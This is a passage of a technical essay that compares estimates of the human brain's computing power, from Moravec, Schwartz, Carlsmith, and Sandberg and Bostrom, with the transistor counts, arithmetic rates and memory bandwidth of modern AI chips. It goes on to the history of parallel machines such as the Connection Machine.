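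Moravec's, Schwartz's and Hillis's results for speed range from 10^11 to 10^18, and each measures a different quantity. Moravec calculated how much the pattern of firing could vary, Schwartz how much arithmetic it would take to imitate every synapse, and Hillis how quickly a thinking machine would have to access its memory. A computer could therefore meet Hillis's requirement and still fall short of Schwartz's by a factor of a million.

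### Current counts

The figure of 86 billion neurons is fairly secure, but the number of synapses is less certain. Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain, so any total depends on an average per neuron. In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo gives a total on the order of 10^14, with about 1,000 inputs per neuron, while Schwartz's 10^15 assumed ten times as many inputs per neuron.

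AMD lists 320 billion transistors for its MI455X, close to the 336 billion in NVIDIA's Rubin. These numbers leave out most of the memory. The memory stacked beside each Rubin processor adds another 2.5 trillion transistors, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. SiliconANGLE reported that NVIDIA counts 220 trillion transistors in a full rack of 72 Rubin chips. The processors account for only 24 trillion, and nearly all the rest must be memory.

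Suppose that one transistor matches one synapse. NVIDIA's Blackwell has about 2 × 10^11 transistors, so it would take about 500 such chips to match 10^14 synapses and about 5,000 to match 10^15. The table repeats this calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | Transistors | Number needed to match 10^14 to 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip of Blackwell's size | 0.2 trillion | 500 to 5,000 |
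| AMD MI455X | 0.32 trillion | about 310 to 3,100 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, processor only | 0.34 trillion | about 300 to 3,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin with its memory | 2.8 trillion | about 35 to 350 |
| Cerebras WSE-3T | 4 trillion | 25 to 250 |
| Rack of 72 Rubin chips, with memory | 220 trillion | about 0.5 to 5 |

Counting memory raises the ratio of a Rubin chip's transistors to a brain's synapses by a factor of eight, and uncertainty about the number of synapses changes it by another factor of ten. Excluding memory, a training cluster of 100,000 Blackwells has 20 to 200 times as many transistors as a brain has synapses.

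### Switching speed reverses the result

A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest synapses take about a millisecond to pass on a signal, as Luo notes. AI chips run more than a million times faster. AMD's MI355X, a chip with 185 billion transistors, has a top clock rate of 2.4 billion steps per second, according to Wccftech.

It would take about 5,400 of these chips to match 10^15 synapses by number. Multiplying each count by its speed gives a very different answer:

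brain: 10^15 synapses × 10^3 signals per second = 10^18 per second

chip: 1.85 × 10^11 transistors × 2.4 × 10^9 steps per second = 4.4 × 10^20 per second.

By this count, one chip outperforms the brain by a factor of 440. Both totals are upper limits, because most neurons fire much less often than 1,000 times a second and most transistors do not switch at every step. But the two methods differ by a factor of 2.4 million, and correcting for idle parts could not plausibly make them agree. We therefore have to drop the assumption that one switch of a transistor is worth one signal through a synapse.

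### What it takes to multiply two numbers

In an artificial neural network, the nearest equivalent of a signal crossing a synapse is multiplying an incoming number by a weight, which a single transistor cannot do.

A simple circuit that multiplies two 8-bit whole numbers by long multiplication needs about 2,000 transistors. It uses 64 small circuits of about 6 transistors each to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, then about 56 one-digit adders of up to 28 transistors each to sum the columns. The number of digit pairs grows with the square of the length, so the same design needs about 8,000 transistors for 16-bit numbers.

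Real chips use far more transistors because they also have to store numbers, move them around and coordinate the work. AMD rates the MI455X at 20.1 petaflops for 8-bit numbers. If it runs at the same 2.4 billion steps per second as the MI355X, it completes about 8.4 million operations per step, or one for every 38,000 transistors. For the same kind of work at 32 bits, its rating falls to 0.315 petaflops, or one operation for every 2.4 million transistors. A transistor count therefore gives little idea of how much arithmetic a chip can do without the number format.

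Brains would also do badly on a test designed for computers. Luo estimates that signals in the nervous system are accurate to about 1 part in 100, compared with 1 in 4.2 billion for a 32-bit number. Averaging across neurons reduces the error, but only by the square root of their number, so a hundred neurons reach 1 part in 1,000. Matching a 32-bit number by averaging alone would take about 2 × 10^15 neurons, more than 20,000 times as many as a person has. Most of what brains and AI do needs far less precision.

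### Moving the data

A synapse stores its strength and applies it to signals in the same place. In an ordinary AI chip, most of the weights are in separate memory, and the processor has to fetch them. Memory transistors and processor transistors therefore each do only part of a synapse's job. Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory hold 2.3 trillion bits and contain about 2.5 trillion transistors, so each memory transistor stores roughly one bit. Memory transistors do no arithmetic.

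NVIDIA's Rubin chip can read up to 22 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading all 288 gigabytes takes about 13 milliseconds. In that time its arithmetic circuits could perform about 650 trillion operations, or about 2,300 for each byte. A program that uses each byte only once or twice therefore leaves most of the arithmetic circuits idle. Language models have this problem when they write an answer, because they must read their weights from memory again for each new token. NVIDIA describes this stage as fundamentally limited by memory.

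Schwartz's figures give very different chip counts depending on whether we count operations or memory traffic. At 50 petaflops each, 20 Rubins would supply 10^18 operations per second. But reading only a one-byte strength for each of 10^15 synapses, 100 times a second, means moving 10^17 bytes per second from memory. That would take about 4,500 Rubins, and more if the program also had to read the short-term state.

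Programmers can reduce memory traffic. For example, a brain simulation could skip the synapses whose neurons are silent. Companies that run language models process many users' requests together, so that one reading of a weight serves all of them. This lowers the cost of each answer but doesn't make the chip more like a brain, because a brain's synapses serve only one person.

### How complicated is one neuron?

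So far these comparisons have treated a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is large enough. Schwartz suspected that real neurons do more, and that one stage of neural processing might equal ten or more stages of electronic switches. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, reported an experiment that quantified this idea.

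The researchers began with a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, from a rat's cortex. They fed it random patterns of incoming pulses and recorded when it fired, millisecond by millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the output from the input. A network needed between five and eight layers to match the simulated cell closely. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors respond more strongly when the voltage around them is already high, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. Von Neumann had similarly suggested that combinations of synapses might matter.

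The number of layers depends on the kind of network the researchers chose, so the result does not establish that each neuron is equivalent to a whole deep network, or that estimates of the brain's computing power are therefore much too low, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for both. *The ELM Neuron* (2023), by Aaron Spieler and colleagues, describes a different kind of model that matched the same simulated neuron with about 8,000 adjustable parameters, where the deep network had used millions. The model has internal variables that fade at different speeds, somewhat like the lingering electrical effects inside a cell.

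The simulated cell had more than a thousand inputs, so 8,000 parameters is fewer than eight per input. Schwartz had allowed five bytes and about ten operations per synapse, which now looks like a sensible guess for this type of cell. However, both experiments imitated a simulation and tested it with random input, so they could not show how much of the cell's complicated behaviour a living brain uses.

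### Model weights and synapses

Many people compare the number of weights (or parameters) in a language model with the number of synapses in a human brain. This is a better match than comparing transistors with synapses, because weights and synapses both have adjustable strengths that store what a system has learned. A brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as a trillion-weight model has weights. NVIDIA is designing its hardware for models with several trillion weights, which would narrow the gap a little.

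Synapses and model weights also have similar precision. A signal accurate to 1 part in 100 carries between 6 and 7 bits, and developers commonly store weights in 4 to 16 bits. But a synapse also changes from moment to moment. Schwartz described effects that last from fifty milliseconds to several days, and some that are permanent. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, and it stores information about recent events separately.

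Computers can also use one weight in many places. A vision network might detect edges by applying the same nine weights, in a 3 × 3 grid, at a million points in a picture. The first stages of the brain's visual system have separate cells for each part of the view. Doing the same job with separate connections at every point would take nine million synapses. Language models also reuse their weights for each token. Counting weights therefore understates how much a network can do compared with a brain that has the same number of synapses.

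The comparison is also difficult because much of the brain handles sight, hearing and movement. Hillis pointed out that patients can still think normally after damage to the area that combines the images from the two eyes, though they have trouble seeing. He imagined reducing the brain to the part needed for thought. Nobody knows how large that part is, and he warned that the rest might be useful in unexpected ways. A blind person, for instance, may use the visual areas for spatial reasoning.

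Models with about a trillion weights can already answer questions on more subjects than any one person can, so a machine can hold a great deal of knowledge with fewer weights than a brain has synapses. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights come to 4 × 10^12 bits, 4,000 times Hillis's estimate of what an adult has learned. Even on the low count of 10^14 synapses, a brain has about 100,000 synapses for each bit of acquired knowledge, far more than Hillis's figure would require.

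Compared with models, brains also learn from less experience and with far more connections. Sixty years is about 2 × 10^9 seconds, so a person with 10^14 synapses has around 50,000 of them for every second of life. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, has one weight for every ten tokens. Giving a model as many weights as a brain has synapses would not make it learn as a person does.

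## How much computing does the brain's work require?

One can estimate how much computing the brain does by taking a piece of it whose job is fairly well understood, finding a program that does the same job, measuring how much computing the program uses, and multiplying by the size of the whole brain relative to that piece. Unlike counting the brain's parts, this method doesn't require deciding how many transistors equal a synapse. But it works only if the program does the same job as the tissue and the rest of the brain resembles the piece.

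### Moravec's two calculations

Moravec had already tried this in 1976, alongside his calculation in bits per second. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and the eye handles about ten images a second, so he treated each image as a picture of a million points. A thin layer of neurons can apply one simple operation to the whole picture, such as subtracting from each point the average brightness around it. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, which is how he arrived at the thousand operations per image that McCarthy used in his challenge. At ten images a second that makes 10,000 operations, and a PDP-10 took 160 seconds over each. Matching the human visual system would therefore take

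10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s.

He cut this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, but the cut was a guess. He added that the total depended on how people wrote the program. Writing it in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language, would take 10 to 100 times as many machines, while rewiring the computers' components for this one job would take far fewer.

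By 1998 Moravec had two more decades of robot vision to draw on, and he started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons. About a million of them, the ganglion cells, send fibres down the optic nerve, and each fibre reports a difference in brightness across one patch of the image or from one moment to the next. In other words, it detects an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, which gives

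10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that the whole brain's work requires 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, converted this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s with a formula fitted to past computers.

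The two calculations give similar figures for the computing needed for a simple operation. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so 160 seconds for a million points is at most 160 instructions per point, compared with 100 in the 1998 calculation. The 1976 calculation scaled up its figure by counting layers of visual cortex and covered only vision, while the 1998 calculation used the size of the whole brain.

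### Scaling by neurons or by volume

Moravec later recalled that in the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and estimated that the brain's work requires 10^13 operations per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies brain simulation, objected that volumes are not comparable because the two tissues have different structures and constraints. He preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that evolution could fill the same space with small neurons or larger ones, using about the same energy and materials. If so, a large neuron presumably does more than a small one.

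The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, is a good test of the two methods. It contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 percent of its mass, according to Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some of them reportedly think almost normally, though some researchers dispute this. Scaling by neuron count assigns four-fifths of the brain's computing to this region, so scaling by volume seems the better choice here.

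But Moravec seems to have underestimated the retina's volume. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. An eyeball is about 2.4 centimetres across, so its inner surface covers about 18 square centimetres, and the retina lines more than half of that. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 0.4 cubic centimetres for the whole retina. At that volume, the brain is about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's total falls to about 4 × 10^12 instructions per second. Scaling by synapses instead of volume gives a higher total, since the brain has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses as the retina. Carlsmith found that Moravec's figure of 10^9 for the retina implies between 10^12 and 10^15 for the brain, depending on these choices.

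### Moravec's checks

Moravec compared his estimate of the brain's computing power with Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Kasparov. Deep Blue's special chips examined chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS could, about 1/30 of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the near-equal match supported the estimate.

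This proves very little, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were equivalent to 10^10 MIPS, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would explain the match equally well. The comparison also depends on Deep Blue's software. A chess program that needed a tenth of the computing would lower the estimate tenfold without any change in Kasparov's brain. Other tasks give absurd answers. In the same paper, Moravec put people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, because we are so slow at arithmetic. The match does show that 3 million MIPS was enough for world-class chess. Carlsmith suggests that recognising objects is a fairer test than board games, because evolution shaped brains to do it.

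Moravec's other check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers had kept to roughly that ratio for decades. But Moravec's explanation was that customers wanted machines that could run through their memory in about a second, and there is no strong reason for a brain to follow the same ratio. Today's AI chips don't follow it. NVIDIA's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory for 50 petaflops, less than 1/100,000 of the memory that Moravec's ratio implies for that speed.

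### Copying the brain in detail

Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second come to only about 1,000 per second for each neuron. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each one.

Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the opposite approach in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They asked what it would take to copy a particular brain in software so closely that the copy behaved like the original, even if nobody understood how it worked. The answer depends on how much detail matters. Grace lists their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible:

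- 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking neural network, which tracks when each neuron fires and how its pulses affect other neurons.
- 10^22 FLOP/s for electrophysiology, which also tracks voltages and currents along each neuron's branches.
- 10^25 FLOP/s for the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells.

The jump to 10^22 FLOP/s comes from dividing each neuron into about 10^4 compartments. With 10^11 neurons, a program has to track 10^15 compartments. The channels that let current through a cell's membrane can open in a tenth of a millisecond, so the program may have to update each compartment 10,000 times a second. That makes 10^19 updates per second, and 10^22 FLOP/s allows a thousand operations for each update.

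Like Schwartz's figure, these estimates are for a faithful copy of the brain, not for a machine that does the same work in another way. AI Impacts (2015) lists even larger published estimates, up to 10^28 FLOP/s, and comments that some do not look credible.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating an amount of computing that would be enough for every cognitive task a human brain can do. He did this partly because a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, needed the result for her estimates of the much larger amount of computing needed to train a system that could do those tasks.

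His preferred method, which he calls mechanistic, models neurons and synapses only in as much detail as the brain's tasks seem to need. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving a pulse between once every ten seconds and once a second. One FLOP per pulse is enough to add a synapse's effect to the receiving neuron, and 100 FLOP would leave room for more complicated effects. This gives

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 pulses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

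Determining when each neuron fires also takes computation. Simple models of this need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron and detailed ones about a million, so 10^11 neurons again need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought learning would fit within the same range, because the usual training procedure for artificial networks only about doubles the computation per step. He expected the brain's other signals to add little. Hormone-like chemicals, for example, spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3 percent as much energy.

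The functional method repeats Moravec's approach with newer programs. Two research groups had trained neural networks to predict exactly when ganglion cells fire in response to natural images or films. Carlsmith estimated that one network needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and the other about 10^8, compared with the 1,000 instructions per second that Moravec had allowed. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

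Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, needs 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed that matching human recognition in full would take a hundred times as much computing, and that the task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions gave estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

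Other estimates scale up from other tasks. The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) began with a program that locates the sources of sounds and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second, though he used 10^16 as a figure he believed would be sufficient. Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, got 10^12 FLOP/s from speech recognition and 10^13 from translation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that machines running at 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity".

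A third approach uses Landauer's principle, a physical limit under which erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce a step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s must be enough to reproduce the brain's work.

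The first of those conditions need not hold, because a computer can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run backwards. Carlsmith relied more on evidence that brains are far from the limit. A single pulse in the cortex uses more than 10^10 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. In 1976 Moravec had likewise calculated that the brain was only about a hundred-millionth as efficient as physics allows. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, for the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so his estimate lowers the ceiling to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

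Carlsmith's last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano's rough figures suggest that NVIDIA's V100 chip moves data faster than the brain over both short and long distances. A V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so perhaps the brain does no more than that. AI Impacts instead used supercomputers, and found that they perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they can follow per second in a large network. If each pulse through a synapse counts as following one connection, the brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not examined these figures closely and gave them little weight.

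Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 percent. He described these as personal judgements in a field without consensus.

### The estimates side by side

The table includes the earlier counts by Schwartz and Hillis. Its rows use different units, so only those in FLOP/s can be compared directly.

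| Estimate | Method | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976, vision only | Image operations on a PDP-10 | PDP-10 computers | 100,000 to 1.6 million |
| Moravec, 1976 | Possible patterns of firing | Bits per second | 4 × 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | Operations per second | 10^13 |
| Hillis, 1988 | Access to stored knowledge | Bits per second | 10^11 |
| Schwartz, 1988 | Imitating every synapse | Operations per second | 10^18 |
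| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | Instructions per second | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Locating sounds, scaled up | Calculations per second | 10^14 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation: spiking network | FLOP/s | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation: electrophysiology | FLOP/s | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation: metabolome | FLOP/s | 10^25 |
| Drexler, 2019 | Speech and translation, scaled up | FLOP/s | 10^12 to 10^13 |
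| Carlsmith, 2020 | Simplified neurons and synapses | FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Neural networks that imitate the retina | FLOP/s | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Image recognition, scaled up | FLOP/s | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Energy needed to erase bits | FLOP/s | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Movement of information | FLOP/s | 10^14 or less; 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

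### Is the retina typical?

The retina changes less with experience than the rest of the brain and has fewer connections. Its signals flow mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many feedback loops. The retina also has to be thin and transparent enough for light to pass through. If learning and feedback take a lot of computing, scaling up from the retina underestimates how much computing the brain does.

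Moravec thought that scaling up from the retina was more likely to overestimate the brain's computing than to underestimate it, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it was not particularly simple compared with other neural circuits and that it probably has a hundred types of cell. Several of the retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it.

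A more serious problem is that the retina does more than Moravec's program, whose 100 instructions cover only edges and movement. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adjusts to daylight and darkness, and suppresses the blur when the eye jumps. These extra jobs must require more computing, but it would be surprising if they required 10,000 to 100,000 times more, which is the gap between his estimate and the one from neural networks.

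### Does a program's cost show what the brain needs?

If a program can do a job, the computation it uses is enough for that job, but a more efficient program might need less. The networks that imitate the retina probably use more than necessary, because their designers wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to reduce the computation. One of them uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on a black-and-white patch of 50 × 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2 needs half as much to recognise objects in larger colour pictures, a task that must include much of the retina's work.

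It is also hard to say what fraction of the brain a program replaces. Carlsmith compared this to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The visual cortex does more than recognize objects. In mice, some of its activity depends on how the animal is moving and where it believes it is in a maze. If image recognition uses 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity rather than 1 percent, the estimate for the whole brain rises tenfold. No experiment has established the actual percentage.

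Language models offer a newer comparison that covers a wider range of work. One of Carlsmith's examples of a human task was reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and language models now do work of this kind. A model with a trillion weights performs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so writing 50 tokens a second takes 10^14 FLOP/s, close to Moravec's figure for the whole brain. The model does not control a body, and its weights do not change as it works, so the comparison does not show that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough for everything a person does. But it does make the very high estimates harder to defend as requirements for intellectual work.

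### Does simulating biology overstate the need?

Computers show how large the overstatement can be. Someone who did not understand the V100 might estimate its power from the computation needed to simulate its transistors. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 steps per second, so at one FLOP per transistor per step, the estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. Programmers have simulated every transistor of the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. Their computer ran at about a billion steps per second, while the simulated chip ran at about a thousand.

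The brain may also use more computation than its work requires. Individual neurons are noisy, and many often carry the same information. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons mostly varies along about ten dimensions. A program might be able to track those ten quantities and ignore the individual cells.

Simplified models can also leave out something essential. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. The main obstacle was that researchers did not know enough about what the worm's neurons do, so a faster computer would not have helped much. This is a reason to distrust low estimates that rest on models nobody has shown to work. It gives little support to high estimates either,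 because nobody has shown that a more detailed model would behave like the worm.

### Where the spread comes from

Estimates of the computing required depend far more on which features of the brain must be reproduced than on how many synapses it has. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the same brain at three levels of detail span a factor of ten million, while uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of only ten.

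People who agree on modeling neurons and synapses disagree most about timing and how complex a neuron is. Carlsmith counted computation for a synapse only when a pulse arrived, at most about once a second. Schwartz updated every synapse 100 times a second, which accounts for much of the gap between his estimate of 10^18 and Carlsmith's range. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

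Estimates for a single neuron vary even more. A simple model that reproduces many firing patterns needs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The deep network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to imitate one cortical neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 for a brain made of such neurons. The later model with about 8,000 parameters would need about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6 × 10^18 for the brain, assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter each millisecond.

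Carlsmith describes a test that the creators of the deep network proposed: try to teach a living neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. Predicting a system can take a lot of computing even if the system can't do much computing of its own, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to simulate but can't be used as one.

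## What did parallel computers contribute?

Even the lower estimates of the brain's computing power far exceeded that of any single processor of the 1970s and 1980s. The brain gets its speed from a huge number of slow parts working at once, so some researchers concluded that AI needed machines built the same way.

### The hundred-step argument

Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, used the slowness of neurons to argue about how the brain must work. In *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), he called the small number of successive steps in intelligent activity the most obvious constraint that biology places on theories of thinking. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), he wrote that people react within a few hundred milliseconds in a wide range of tasks. That is about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch, so there is time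 for only about a hundred successive neural steps. The best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps, according to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*.

A brain that carried out instructions one at a time, as an ordinary computer does, would be far too slow, so many neurons must work at once. They also can't send each other complicated messages. Feldman calculated that a neuron firing 100 times a second conveys only about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. He inferred that the brain's knowledge must lie mostly in its connections, and researchers who built models on this principle became known as connectionists.

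Parallelism alone does not make every method practical, however. Each eye sends the brain about a million fibres. Checking for a line between every pair of points, with one neuron per pair, would take 10^12 neurons, ten times as many as the brain has.

Schwartz called the shortage of time "only a weak clue". If one neural stage does the work of ten or more electronic ones, a response that takes a tenth of a second may be equivalent to a hundred or more electronic stages. He also thought hundreds of different wiring schemes would fit the evidence. If someone received an unknown computer with trillions of parts and knew only that it finished its work in a few hundred stages, they could have very little confidence in any guess about how it worked.

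Feldman's argument is convincing about quick tasks such as recognising a face. It does not apply to working out a proof, which may take hours and therefore millions of neural steps. It also does not show that an intelligent machine has to be parallel, because a fast enough serial computer can imitate many neurons by taking them in turn. The case for parallel computers was mainly about cost and speed. A processor that takes a step every nanosecond completes a million steps in a millisecond, but a brain has about 10^11 neurons, so even at one step per neuron the processor is 100,000 times too slow.

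### Moravec's sorting network

In 1976 a small computer, somewhat slower than a PDP-10, cost about $1,000 when bought in bulk. Moravec thought a million of these would match a person, and expected that much computing to cost a million dollars within ten years. The difficulty was getting the separate computers to work together. A shared memory would have cost much more than the processors, so he proposed that they send one another messages through a sorting network that extended a design by K. E. Batcher.

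The network's basic part is a circuit that compares two numbers. The numbers enter one binary digit at a time, starting with the most significant, and at the first difference the circuit directs the smaller number to one output and the larger to the other. Sorting N numbers takes

N × log2(N) × (log2(N) + 1) / 4

of these circuits, or about 28,000 for 1,024 numbers. Moravec used them to deliver messages as follows:

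- A sorter arranges all the messages by destination, with the most urgent first in each group.
- The network adds a blank message for each destination at the head of its group, and swaps the blank's contents with those of the urgent message behind it.
- Another sorter puts the messages back in their original order. Each processor receives the most urgent message addressed to it, along with either a receipt for the message it sent or, if a more urgent one got through instead, the message itself.

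The number of sorting chips needed per processor grows slowly as the network gets larger. With 1,024 processors, the network needs about four chips per processor, and a message takes two microseconds. With a million, it needs about thirteen per processor, and a message takes six microseconds. Moravec doubted that anyone would have to build the larger version, since a thousand sufficiently fast processors would be enough.

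He also sketched programming languages for the machine. In his version of Lisp, a processor evaluating a function of three arguments gives each argument to a free processor and waits for the answers. If the function calls itself, as in a search through chess moves, the work quickly spreads across the machine. In his version of Algol, the programmer marks statements that can run at the same time. A computer can set A to 3, B to 4 and C to 6 at once, but it has to wait for those values before adding them.

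### The Connection Machine

Hillis first described the Connection Machine in a 1981 MIT memo, according to *Connection Machine*, an online history of the computer. He then helped found the company Thinking Machines to build it, with backing from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Moravec had favoured fewer, faster processors, but the Connection Machine had up to 65,536 very simple ones. Each handled one bit at a time, and those in the second model, the CM-2, had at most 32 kilobytes of memory each. An ordinary computer controlled the machine, and all the active processors carried out the same instruction at once, each on its own data.

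David Waltz, who worked for Thinking Machines, argued in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (1988) that parallel computers offered more performance for the money. To make a serial computer faster, engineers had to pack its circuits more tightly or use exotic materials, and then pay for elaborate cooling. Doubling its power usually more than doubled its cost. A parallel computer with twice as many processors might cost less than twice as much, because the processors shared disks, power supplies and control circuits. Waltz estimated that Thinking Machines' Connection Machine cost about a twentieth as much as a serial supercomputer for the same performance. He also expected mass production to lower processor prices as fast as memory prices, which had fallen tenfold every five years, and used this trend to predict when brain-equivalent hardware would be affordable.

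The twentyfold advantage was in the cost of standard operations such as additions. A buyer got that advantage only on problems that kept the processors busy. Moravec's robot program did not keep them busy, and it ran only about twice as fast on a Connection Machine as on his desktop computer.

### One program, or learning

Nobody could write a separate program for each of 65,536 processors. Waltz saw two practical alternatives. Programmers could write a single program and have every processor run it on different data, which he called data-level parallelism. Or they could let the machine learn, so that each processor acquired its own code or data from experience.

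He and his colleague Craig Stanfill used data-level parallelism for medical diagnosis. They stored one past patient in each processor and sent a new patient's symptoms to all of them at once. Every processor calculated how closely its patient matched, and the system suggested the diagnosis of the closest matches. Nobody had to extract rules from doctors, who often don't know what rules they use. But the system could not work out that a dose should depend on a patient's weight.

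Waltz gave NETtalk as an example of learning. This neural network started with random connections and, after repeated training on the pronunciations of 4,500 words, could pronounce new English words fairly well. Waltz expected such methods to produce only parts of an intelligent system, because infants are born with highly organised senses and he doubted that a large random network could organise itself into a mind. Modern AI training combines parallel computing with learning, as every chip runs much the same program on different data and the network learns things that nobody programmed into it.

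### Amdahl's law and neural networks

Under Amdahl's law, the serial part of a job severely limits the speed-up from a machine with 65,536 processors. If 1 percent of a job is serial, the full machine runs it 1 / (0.99/65,536 + 0.01), or about 100, times faster than one processor would. Just 100 processors would run it about 50 times faster, so the other 65,436 only double the speed. To get even half the ideal speed-up from the full machine, the serial share has to be below about 1 part in 65,000. The formula also leaves out the time that processors spend exchanging data.

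*An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, by Zhang, Mckenna, Waltz and colleagues, showed how to train neural networks efficiently on a parallel computer. Back-propagation is the standard way to calculate the correction to each weight, working backwards from the output layer. The team gave each processor one column of the network. Each processor multiplied its input by a weight, added the result to a running total and passed the input to its neighbour, and all the processors repeated these steps together. Communication took only about a third of the time.

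To use more processors, they copied the network, gave each copy a different training example and added up the corrections. Combining the results took much less than 1 percent of the running time, so speed grew almost in proportion to the number of processors. From a run on about 4,000 processors, they calculated that a full machine would handle 180 million connections per second when running a network, compared with 50 million for a Cray X-MP supercomputer and 250,000 for a Sun-3 workstation. In training, it would update 40 million weights per second.

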